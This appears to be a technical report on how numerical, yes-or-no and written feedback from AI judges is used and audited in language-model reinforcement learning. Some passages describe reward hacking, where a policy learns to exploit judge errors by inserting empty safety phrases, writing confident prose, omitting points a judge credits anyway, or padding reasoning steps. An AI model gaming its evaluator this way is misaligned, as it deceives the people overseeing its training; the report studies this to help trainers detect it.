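# Numerical, yes-or-no and written feedback from AI judges in language model alignment: information, reliability and use

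## The three forms of feedback and how they enter training

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers train the model further. The model answers questions, a person or a program judges the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the better ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, and the model being trained is called the *policy*. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a study of how models learn to reason, describes the policy as repeatedly picking the next token (a word or a piece of one), based on the question and what it has written so far, until the response is complete. The *judge* is a second language model, or sometimes another copy of the policy, that evaluates the response to the question.

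At first the judges were people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with human judgments, estimates that a human label costs between one dollar and more than ten, while a label from a model costs less than a cent. At those prices, 100,000 labels would cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model. Volume matters as much as price, because reinforcement learning needs judgments of responses the policy has just written. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced a training method now in wide use, sampled 64 responses to each question it drew from a pool of about 144,000, so a single pass over the pool would produce more than nine million responses to score.

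Lambert describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and model labels as consistent but systematically biased. A statistical survey that shares his title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), formally describes the switch to AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response to another with the probability that the judge does. Any bias or overconfidence in the judge can then distort the policy's training objective. AI judges have not replaced people entirely. In the first system of this kind, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), a model judged harmlessness while humans still judged helpfulness.

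### Rating, verdict and critique

Suppose someone asks what to take for a sprained ankle. The policy recommends ibuprofen, gives a correct dose and advises taking it with food, but omits the warning that people on blood thinners should ask a doctor first. A judge could respond in any of three forms. (The figures and the wording are invented.)

A *rating* is a judgment on a numerical scale: 7 out of 10.

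A *verdict* is a judgment of yes or no, pass or fail. On the criterion "states the warning", this response fails.

A *critique* is a judgment in ordinary language: "The drug, the dose and the advice about food are correct. The answer omits the warning for people who take blood thinners, which belongs right after the dose."

One judge might hold all three opinions at once, but each gives the trainer different information. A 7 would also fit a response that includes the warning but muddles the dose. The fail identifies the exact fault, but only because somebody thought of the criterion beforehand, and it doesn't show whether the dose is right. The critique states both the fault and how to fix it. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that written feedback can include diagnoses of errors, comparisons between several attempts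 and concrete suggestions for revision, which a bare score cannot. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023) give an example from summarization in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback for text generation. The summary "AI can change industries", of a passage that also raised ethical worries, gets 1 for fluency, 0.7 for relevance and the comment "Misses the ethical concerns." That omission presumably explains the missing 0.3, but nobody could identify it from the 0.7 alone.

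Much training data takes a fourth form, the *pairwise preference*, which is a judgment of which of two responses is better. This report treats it as a binary signal about a pair. If a second ankle answer does include the warning, the judge picks that one, and the record shows only which answer won. It omits the reason, the margin and whether either answer was any good, since one of two dangerous answers can still win. Fernandes and colleagues note that people find such comparisons easier to give than scores. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) allows a tie as a third outcome.

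The line between a rating and a verdict is partly a convention. Fernandes and colleagues and Metz and colleagues both classify good-or-bad labels as numerical feedback, which is reasonable because a pass becomes a 1 and a fail a 0 in training. Some systems also use scales that fall between the two. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training models that write research reports, gives each criterion a whole number from 0 to 4, and the judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, marks criteria for such reports as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The two terms are still useful because a judge model that answers "How good is this?" well may answer "Does this state the warning?" badly, or the reverse.

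Researchers collected all of these forms of feedback from people before they collected them from models. Fernandes and colleagues record free-text comments to a dialogue model from 2017, some of which contained a hint or the correct answer, and five-star ratings of translations and good-or-bad labels on responses from 2018. Pairwise preferences became the standard after Christiano and colleagues trained agents on them in 2017 and OpenAI used human rankings at scale for InstructGPT in 2022. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), human labeling became a bottleneck as models grew. By then, DeepMind's dialogue system Sparrow had broken good conduct into separate rules and asked people about each, which is close to a checklist of verdicts. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, had a model write critiques and state preferences based on a list of principles, and reinforcement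 learning from AI feedback became the general name for replacing the human judge with a model.

### What the judge gives and what the trainer uses

The form in which a judge gives its opinion need not be the form in which training uses it. The *reward* is the number that the training algorithm finally works with, whatever the judge produced. The need for a number comes from the policy gradient, the calculation behind most reinforcement learning of language models:

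$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is a response sampled from the policy π, and θ is the policy's parameters. The second factor is the direction in which to change the parameters to make this response more likely. The first factor, the reward *r*, sets how far to go in that direction, and a negative reward reverses it. The reward must be a number, so a written comment such as "The answer omits the warning" cannot serve as *r*.

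A rating needs little conversion before it can be used in training. *DEEPRUBRIC* divides its 0-to-4 scores by four. Verdicts on several criteria can be combined into one score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) adds the weights of the satisfied criteria and divides by the total positive weight. A judge can also reduce its own critique to a number. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 graded short stories by a small model, Qwen3-8B, by writing detailed reasoning about each story's merits and then giving a score. Training on the score alone discards that reasoning. The scores also vary: independent gradings of a single story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100, so a three-point gap between two stories may be just noise.

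Some trainers first fit a *reward model*, a separate network that learns from stored judgments to score new responses. Metz and colleagues show how the fitting depends on the form of the feedback. With ratings, the network minimizes the squared difference between its prediction and the given score. Preferences provide no score to match, so the network learns values under which the preferred item would probably be chosen. Their experiments use simulated robots and driving tasks, not language models, but both methods are standard. Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

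One system may use several of these routes. Training for Step 3.5 Flash uses fixed rules to check logic, code and instruction-following. For science and mathematics, it uses a model as verifier, which beat a rule-based mathematics checker by 2.0% on average over 450 training steps. For tasks with no right answer, a judge compares each response with a fixed reference response, and the response's estimated chance of winning becomes its reward.

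A critique can also enter training as text. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders methods by how much of the feedback's language they keep. Some show the policy the full critique alongside the corrected response during training. Others use the judgment only to select which responses the policy should imitate. Methods that reduce a judgment to a score for each reasoning step keep less, and those that reduce a comparison of two responses to a single number keep the least.

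Keeping feedback as text does not guarantee that the policy learns from it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, describe the usual reward as "a single bit of information per rollout", a rollout being one sampled attempt. In their setup, the policy answers, receives a critique, and answers again with the critique in view. But users want a good first answer, before any critique exists. When Song, Chen and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to both attempts, the second improved but the first hardly did. They had to design training objectives that transfer the benefit of the critique to the first attempt.

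Scores can also be converted into text. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) sorted toxicity scores into five bands named from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". It trained a model on the model's own outputs with these labels in front, then prompted it for "nontoxic" text. An earlier method, Quark, had done the same with five artificial tokens instead of English phrases. The average worst-case toxicity was 0.082 with the phrases and 0.148 with Quark, though the comparison used Quark's published model, so other differences in training may have contributed. Turning a score into a phrase adds no information about the response, so any gain from the wording must come from what the model had already learned about those words. Richer text did worse. When GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote unconstrained comments on summaries, the trained model beat its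 own starting point in only 51% of comparisons, which is no improvement.

### The group-relative advantage

A reward of 0.7 means little by itself. On an easy question it may be the policy's worst attempt, on a hard one its best. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, and the result is the *advantage*: how much better a response is than what the policy could otherwise expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, takes its baseline from other responses to the same question. The policy writes *G* responses, the judge's feedback gives each a reward, and the advantage of response *i* is

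$$A_i = r_i - \bar r, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose a judge checks whether each of eight answers to the ankle question "states the warning". Two pass and earn a reward of 1, and six fail and earn 0, so the mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives each pass an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. Training therefore lowers the probability of the correct dose in the six failures along with the rest of the text, because a single number per response can't identify which sentence was at fault.

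*DeepSeekMath* also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For pass-or-fail rewards with *k* passes in a group of *G*, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives this as √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, which is 0.433 for two passes out of eight. The advantages become 1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a fail. Software may give slightly different values. A course by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by *G* − 1 rather than *G* before taking the root and would give 1.62 and −0.54.

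Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation at all. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues against it, because the standard deviation is small for questions on which nearly every response passes or nearly every response fails, and dividing by a small number inflates the weight of those questions. Bay and Yearick's formulas give the size of the effect. Without division, a group of eight responses with one pass pulls the policy from the failing responses toward the passing one 44% as strongly as an evenly split group does. Division raises this to 66%, which may suit someone who wants the policy to learn more from rare successes. With or without division, a group in which all eight pass or all eight fail has only zero advantages, so the policy learns nothing from it.

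Subtracting the mean also removes errors that affect every response in the group equally. If a judge gives every response two points too many, the mean also rises by two and the advantages don't change. Errors that favor some responses over others remain. Suppose one of the six failing ankle answers contains the sentence "Always be careful with medicines", and the judge mistakes this for the warning. Three responses now pass, and the mean is 0.375. The answer with the empty sentence gets an advantage of 0.625, the same as each of the two answers with a real warning, so the policy will write that sentence more often.

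Anyone who trains on a judge's feedback therefore needs to know how much the signal conveys about what was right or wrong in a response, and how reliable it is, especially once the policy has begun to adapt to it. A more informative signal is not necessarily more reliable. The critique of the ankle answer conveys more than the fail verdict alone, but its two sentences also give the judge more chances to make a mistake.

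## Estimating how much information each form can carry

Before collecting feedback, a trainer can use information theory to calculate the maximum information that one judgment can carry. This is measured in *bits*, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. How much of that maximum the policy learns depends on the judge's accuracy and on how the training algorithm uses the judgment.

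### Entropy and mutual information

The *entropy* of a judgment is its average surprise. An outcome with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so rare outcomes surprise more. Averaging over the possible outcomes *r* of a judgment *R* gives

$$H(R) = \sum_r p(r)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(r)}$$

If half of the policy's responses pass, a pass and a fail each have a surprise of 1 bit, so the verdict's entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no judgment. If only 5% pass, a pass has a surprise of 4.32 bits and a fail only 0.07, so the average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.29 bits. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that proves several bounds of this kind, notes that an expert can supply a rare success directly, while a policy must find it by sampling. At a 5% pass rate, the expert's correct response provides 4.32 bits at once, but the policy needs about twenty attempts to find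 one, so its yield per attempt is well below one bit.

A rating from 0 to 10 has eleven possible values. If the judge used them all equally often, the entropy would be log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. If the judge instead gave an 8 half the time, a 7 in 30% of cases and a 9 in 20%, the entropy would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits. A trainer can estimate the entropy of any judge's ratings by counting how often each rating occurs in a few hundred judgments.

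Entropy counts all variation in the judgments, including variation that has nothing to do with the responses. A judge that flipped a coin would produce verdicts with a full bit of entropy. What the trainer wants is the *mutual information* between the judgment and the response's true quality *Q*, which is how much the judgment reduces uncertainty about the quality:

$$I(Q;R) = H(R) - H(R \mid Q)$$

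The last term measures the judge's noise, which is the entropy that remains in the judgment once the true quality is fixed. Suppose half of all responses are good, and a judge gets 10% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones wrong. Its verdicts have 1 bit of entropy, but 0.47 bits remain even when the response's true quality is known. The verdict therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about quality, so a 10% error rate removes nearly half of what it could carry.

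The loss is worse when good responses are rare. If 5% are good, the same judge correctly passes 4.5% of all responses and wrongly passes 9.5%, so more than two thirds of its passes are wrong. Its verdicts have an entropy of 0.58 bits, twice that of a perfect judge's, but they carry only 0.12 bits about quality.

The same subtraction applies to ratings. A scale from 0 to 100 could carry 6.66 bits, but in the short-story grading described earlier, repeated scores for one story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If that noise follows a bell curve, it accounts for about 4.2 of those bits, leaving at most 2.4, about as much as an error-free scale with five or six grades would carry.

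These calculations assume random errors and apply only to responses like those used to measure the error rate. If the judge has an exploitable error, the policy learns to trigger it, and the error rate rises during training. Verdicts that each carried 0.53 bits at the start may carry far less by the end.

### Response groups that teach nothing

Under GRPO, as noted earlier, the policy learns nothing from a response group in which all verdicts agree. If the policy passes a given question with probability *p*, all *G* verdicts agree with probability

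$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight responses, the chance that all get the same verdict is 0.8% at a 50% pass rate and 66% at a pass rate of 5% or 95%. Nearly all the groups with uniform verdicts consist of eight fails at 5% and eight passes at 95%.

| Pass rate | Bits per verdict, no errors | Bits per verdict, 10% errors | Uniform groups of 8, no errors | Uniform groups of 64, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
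| 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.8% | almost none |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 17% | almost none |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.12 | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 92% | 53% |

The pass rate in the formula is for a single question, so an average over many questions can mislead. If the policy passes half of its questions 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but two thirds of its groups are uniform. Uniform groups still carry some information, since eight fails suggest that the question is too hard for now, but subtracting the group's mean discards that information.

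Judging errors make uniform groups rarer, which can look like an improvement. With a true pass rate of 5% and the 10% error rate from before, 30% of groups of eight are uniform, compared with 66% without errors. But in 38% of all groups, every response is bad and the verdicts differ only because the judge made a mistake. The policy then shifts toward the bad responses that passed.

Larger groups help with rare successes, though less than the number of verdicts suggests. Suppose a question has one right answer, the judge checks only the final answer, and of eight responses, five give 12, two give 15 and one gives 18. Either one of those three answers is right or none is, so the eight verdicts have only four possible outcomes and together carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In general, as *sft v rl* proves, a group with *M* distinct final answers carries at most log₂(*M* + 1) bits. The bound doesn't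 apply to a judge of whole essays, where no two responses are alike. Ratings that use more values should produce fewer ties than verdicts, and the comparison of the two forms below gives measured rates.

### What a critique can carry

A critique's length also limits how much information it can carry, but only very loosely. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the information in one token at 16 bits at most, because a model chooses each token from about 100,000 options. Most tokens are fairly predictable from the preceding text, and a well-trained model gains only about 3 bits from each. The critique of the ankle answer in the previous section is about 30 tokens long, so it could carry 480 bits by the first figure and 90 by the second.

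Most of those bits concern wording. "The answer omits the warning" and "There is no mention of the warning" are different strings with the same content. To count only the content, suppose the drug, the dose, the advice about food and the warning were each as likely to be right as wrong. The critique contains 4 bits about whether each one is right. It contains 3 more about where the warning belongs, if there were eight equally likely places, for a total of 7 bits.

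Even 7 bits may be an overestimate. If the policy already names the right drug 99 times in 100, being told whether the drug is right provides about 0.08 bits on average, not 1. A remark about something that doesn't affect the answer's quality adds no useful information, however long it is. A false remark does harm, as when a critique calls a correct dose too high and pushes the policy toward a wrong one. A critique's token count therefore doesn't measure how much true, relevant and new information it gives the policy.

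A small amount of the right information can still change the problem entirely. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyze a learner that must find a hidden solution of several steps, with a fixed number of options at each step. They calculate how the difficulty grows under different kinds of feedback, where difficulty means roughly how many attempts can still reveal something new about the reward. With five steps and ten options per step, their formulas grow as follows:

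| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows in proportion to | With 5 steps and 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | options to the power of steps | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | options × steps | 50 |
| The correction of the first wrong step | steps | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

Entropy explains the gap between the first two rows. A random first guess is right once in 100,000 times, so the verdict is almost certainly a fail and carries about 0.0002 bits. The position of the first wrong step in the same guess carries 0.52 bits, nearly 3,000 times as much.

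Xu and colleagues also prove that feedback from which the learner can recover the reward never makes the problem harder than the reward alone would. Both results assume that the feedback is unbiased, which is the most doubtful assumption for an AI judge, and that the learner can tell which explanations the feedback rules out. Under the paper's definitions, the learner learns nothing from random text. The experiments, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 plays Battleship and Minesweeper, compare strategies for using written feedback rather than different forms of feedback, so only the proofs support the advantage of richer feedback.

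### Reducing a critique to a score

If a trainer computes a score from a critique and nothing else, the score cannot carry more information about the response than the critique did. This is the *data-processing inequality*. For a critique *C* and a score *S* computed from it,

$$I(Q;S) \le I(Q;C)$$

The four facts about the ankle answer show how much information is lost. A critique that identifies which are right carries 4 bits. A score from 0 to 4 for the number of correct facts carries 2.03 bits, because a 3 could mean that any one of the four is wrong. A single verdict on whether all four are right carries 0.34 bits, because only one answer in sixteen passes. Four separate verdicts would also carry 4 bits, but adding them up would reduce this to 2.03.

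A weighted sum could avoid the loss of information. With weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, each combination of right and wrong facts gives a different total, so the total preserves all 4 bits. Training would gain little from this, because the policy gradient multiplies the whole response's update by the total without identifying which facts were right. The inequality limits how much information a score can contain, but the algorithm may use less.

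*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) builds its case for training on text partly on this loss.

The inequality has a limitation that matters when the judge is a copy of the policy. Such a judge has no information that the policy lacks, so strictly speaking, its critique adds almost nothing to what the policy and its response already contain. The critique may still help. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that the classical theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, while for a real learner, computation can create usable information. For example, a large number determines its prime factors, so stating them adds zero bits, but it saves the reader a lot of computation. Similarly, a critique may point to an error on line 37 that the policy could have found but didn't. Methods that train a policy on its own critiques depend on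 critiques helping in this way.

### The estimate of one bit per episode

John Schulman applied this kind of accounting to reinforcement learning in 2025, in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from an AI company. In the policy gradient, only the advantage *A* depends on the reward. The direction that it scales depends on the policy and the response alone. If *U* is the update and *F* is the unknown rule that assigns rewards, then, given the training so far,

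$$I(U;F) \le H(A)$$

The update may change billions of parameters, but all its information about the reward comes from one number. A pass-or-fail reward provides about 1 bit per *episode* (one complete response and its reward). Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers token by token, provides some information with every token. For a response thousands of tokens long, Schulman estimates that supervised fine-tuning provides roughly 1,000 times as much information per token.

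The estimate can be used to predict how many parameters training needs to change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each one, called an adapter. The adapter's *rank* sets its size, and rank 1 is the smallest. Schulman trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each. At 1 bit per sample, the adapter had to absorb about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, which should be enough, and it reached the same peak performance as training all the weights. On a larger and harder set of problems with Qwen3-8B, adapters of different ranks and full training again learned almost identically, once Schulman had tuned the learning rate for each.

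Even 320,000 bits is an upper limit. If every problem had a 5% pass rate, the verdicts would carry about 92,000 bits. If every problem had one right answer, the bound for groups would be 5.04 bits per 32 samples, or about 50,000 bits in all. Thinking Machines notes that the total would be zero if the policy never earned a reward.

Longer responses reduce the information per token further. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calculates that a verdict supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token when a response contains 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and less than 0.000001 bits per token when it contains a million. It adds that partial credit could raise the maximum information per reward, in theory to 32 bits for a 32-bit number, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a reward.

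### Testing the estimate and the replies to it

Later experiments confirm that small adapters are enough. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on difficult mathematics and reached 79.29% accuracy at both rank 1 and rank 4. Accuracy fell to 4.7% at rank 128, but the study used the same training recipe at every rank, so unstable optimization probably caused the drop.

It is less clear whether small adapters suffice because the reward carries few bits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained only 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, occupying 26 bytes (208 bits), and raised its accuracy on grade-school word problems from 76% to 91%. Training used 7,500 problems, with four samples per problem and three passes, for a total of 90,000 verdicts and up to 90,000 bits. The adapter could store less than 1% of that, so the useful change to the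 model was far smaller than the most the reward could have supplied. The simplest explanation is that the model could already solve these problems and needed only a small change, in which case a small adapter would have been enough even with a much richer reward.

One reply to the estimate is that the arithmetic is correct, but most of the many bits from supervised training concern details that don't affect success, while the few bits from a verdict all concern success. Morris and colleagues describe how, over many samples, the features of a response that matter vary with the reward and the rest average out. A model that copies given answers can't tell the two apart and must learn both. Their results fit this account. With the same 13 parameters, supervised fine-tuning reached only 83%, and with 120 parameters it reached 84%, against 95% for reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't entirely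 clean, because the supervised model copied answers from a dataset while the reinforcement learning model learned from its own.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize* (2026) directly measured the stored information in models trained on addition. Supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. Both reached the same accuracy, so the extra bits didn't improve it, which supports the reply. But GRPO stored about a third as much, a far smaller gap than the per-token arithmetic suggests. According to the study, the one-bit limit applies to what GRPO can learn about answers the model doesn't produce, so the model can still memorize answers it produces often.

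The reply is strongest when the reward checks for a known right answer, as it did in all these experiments. With an AI judge, the bit records whether the judge approved of the response. It reflects the intended objective only to the extent that the judge is accurate, and a biased judge conveys information about its own bias just as efficiently.

Another reply is that the limit comes from a particular kind of reward, and Thinking Machines agrees that it isn't fundamental to reinforcement learning. *sft v rl* proves that if a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on every token of a response, the ceiling rises from 1 bit to as many bits as there are tokens. Verdicts on each reasoning step give a ceiling between these two.

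Feedback that carries more bits can speed up learning, but the speedup is much smaller than the increase in bits. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a teacher model scored every token that a student model wrote. The student reached the teacher's level in under 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning with one reward per response. This reduced computation by a factor of 50 to 100, partly because the student could train on shorter responses. But the teacher was the model that those 70 steps had produced, so the token-level scores only had to pass on a solution that reinforcement learning had already found. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) recommends using one reward per response for models able to discover better behavior, and token-level supervision to compress that behavior into a smaller model.

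*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density* (Gernitis, 2026), a Stanford student project, compared three rewards under the same algorithm. The smallest adapter matched full training with all three, so denser rewards did not require larger adapters. But each run used only 1,600 responses, so even the densest reward may not have supplied enough information to fill the smallest adapter. More bits did not bring higher accuracy either. Accuracy started at 37.5% and rose to about 52% with one verdict per response on the final answer, and to 43% with token-by-token scores from a teacher. With scores for each reasoning step, from a model that never saw the right answer, it peaked at 48% and then fell to zero. The step scores were added together, so the policy got a higher reward by writing more steps, until it reached the length limit without giving an answer. The test set had only 100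 problems, so each result is uncertain by about 5 points, which is too little to explain the collapse.

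## Measuring a judge's errors before training on its feedback

The estimates above are for a known error rate. In practice, a trainer has to measure the judge's error rate on the task at hand, because a judge that does well on one kind of response may do badly on another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth at matching people's preferences between chatbot answers but second to last at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

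### The steps of an audit

An audit begins with responses from the current policy to the kind of prompts that training will use, because another model would make different mistakes, which the judge may catch more or less easily. The sample should include the cases the judge is most likely to get wrong. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with breaches of research integrity, audited 200 responses to each of five framings of the request. People agreed least, both with each other and with the judges, on responses to the covert requests.

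The trainer then needs trustworthy labels for these responses. Three people labeled the *SciIntBench* sample using the judges' rubric, and all three agreed on 88.3% of it. The trainer should also decide beforehand whose label counts, since this can change the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

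Next, the judge repeats each judgment several times with nothing changed. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026), which had a model rate peer reviews, at first found almost no stability (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.09) because the prompt version had changed.

The trainer should vary the prompt only after that, by rephrasing the instruction without changing its meaning and, if the judge compares pairs, swapping the order of the responses. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), rewording the instruction changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

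The last step is to compute error rates against the trusted labels, both overall and for each criterion. These rates should include outputs that the software cannot read. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 science answers against ten criteria each. With a pass mark of five criteria, the judge made the right pass-or-fail decision on 92.8% of the answers with readable verdicts. Another 30 outputs were unreadable, and counting those as wrong decisions lowers accuracy to 79.5%.

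### Repeatability, validity and the kinds of error

Repeating a judgment measures the judge's *repeatability*, or how consistently it gives the same response the same judgment. *Validity* is how well the judgments match the true quality of the responses. A judge can be repeatable without being valid. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the tests by Norman and colleagues, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Yet when given each pair of answers in both orders, it favored one position 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Its chance-corrected agreement with the right labels for correct and incorrect answers was 0.29, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

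*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, draws the same distinction. On one criterion, its three judges had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.41 with each other, but their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. These low correlations are limited evidence against the judges, because the human annotators' own chance-corrected agreement was 0.09, and even a perfect judge might correlate weakly with their average score. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) avoids this problem because its nine annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.967, so noise in the labels could explain little of any gap between people and judges.

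A judge's errors differ in what they do to training:

- A *random error* does not depend on the response's features, among responses of the same true quality. It slows learning but favors no particular behavior.
- A *systematic error* follows a pattern. The judge may be too generous overall, prefer whichever answer it reads first, or overrate confident prose.
- An *exploitable error* is a systematic error in the policy's favor that the policy can learn to trigger. Overrating confident prose is exploitable, because the policy controls its own tone. Preferring the first answer is not, because the policy doesn't control the order.

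*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) contains an example of systematic error. On a scale from 1 to 5, a human annotator gave three research systems average scores of 1.96, 2.16 and 2.71. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked them in the same order but scored them all too high, with averages of 2.88, 3.32 and 4.42. GRPO would cancel a constant excess, but this one grew from 0.9 points for the lowest-rated system to 1.7 for the highest, so it also exaggerated the differences between systems.

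Zhu found errors that a policy could probably exploit. The science answers consisted of known statements, so the right verdict on every criterion was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of unmet criteria but rejected only 0.1% of met ones. In an answer about refrigerators, it gave credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. A policy trained on these verdicts could learn to leave out points that the judge credits anyway.

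### Measuring the noise in ratings

For ratings, the audit splits the variance of the scores into two parts. One is the variance between responses, $\sigma_b^2$. The other is the variance among repeated ratings of the same response, $\sigma_w^2$, which is noise. The *intraclass correlation* is the share that lies between responses:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) equals 1 if the judge repeats every rating exactly and 0 if the ratings of different responses differ only by noise. A mistake that the judge makes every time it rates a response counts as variance between responses, so the ICC measures only repeatability. To check validity, the trainer also compares the judge's average ratings with trusted ones.

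Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini rate two answers to each of 29 questions on a scale from 1 to 10, with every answer rated 50 times. Variation within questions, which Yagubyan attributes to noise, made up 44.7% of the variance in the ratings. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was about 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so if one answer gets a single 8 and another gets a single 9, that does not show that the second is better.

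The same judges also chose the better of the two answers 50 times for each question. On average, 13.6% of these choices went against the majority, and it took 11 votes for a majority to match the 50-vote result 95% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's word choices less random, reduced the share of choices against the majority to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

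Both judges are old by now, since OpenAI released them in July 2024 and April 2025. Newer models usually repeat themselves better:

- In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings had an ICC of 0.977 over three runs at temperature zero.
- In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), the chance-corrected agreement between three runs was 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5.
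- In *ListQA* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B gave the same score in all five runs for 86% to 90% of 9,045 answers, even at a temperature of 0.7.
- For verdicts at temperature zero, Norman and colleagues measured a repeatability of about 0.98 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on both human preferences and correct answers. The average over 16 judges was 0.94 on the preferences and 0.91 on the harder correctness questions.

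These studies used different tasks and settings, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves.

Averaging repeated ratings also reduces noise. The mean of *k* ratings has a noise variance of $\sigma_w^2/k$, which gives it an ICC of

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k\,\text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 20 plans for a space mission five times each. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.748 for a single rating and 0.937 for the mean of five, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Averaging does not reduce systematic errors, because they are the same in every repeat.

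### Measuring errors in verdicts and critiques

Suppose the trusted labels identify 100 good and 100 bad responses. The judge fails 12 of the good ones and passes 20 of the bad ones, so its false rejection rate is 12% and its false acceptance rate is 20%. The combined error rate of 16% doesn't show which kind of error is more common. The two separate rates together determine how much of the training signal remains (see the section on verdicts).

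With only 100 responses behind each rate, both are uncertain. The usual 95% interval for a rate *p* measured on *n* responses is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives 0.20 ± 0.078 for false acceptance, or roughly 12% to 28%, and roughly 6% to 18% for false rejection. The difference between the two rates could therefore be due to chance. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many responses, so the trainer would need 400 bad responses to narrow the interval for false acceptance to about 16% to 24%.

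The formula also assumes that the judge's errors are independent. A judge often makes the same error on several responses to the same question, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the formula suggests. Zhu therefore resampled whole questions instead of single answers. The resulting interval for the 10.4% false acceptance rate ran from 5.5% to 15.5%, even with ten verdicts on each of 180 answers.

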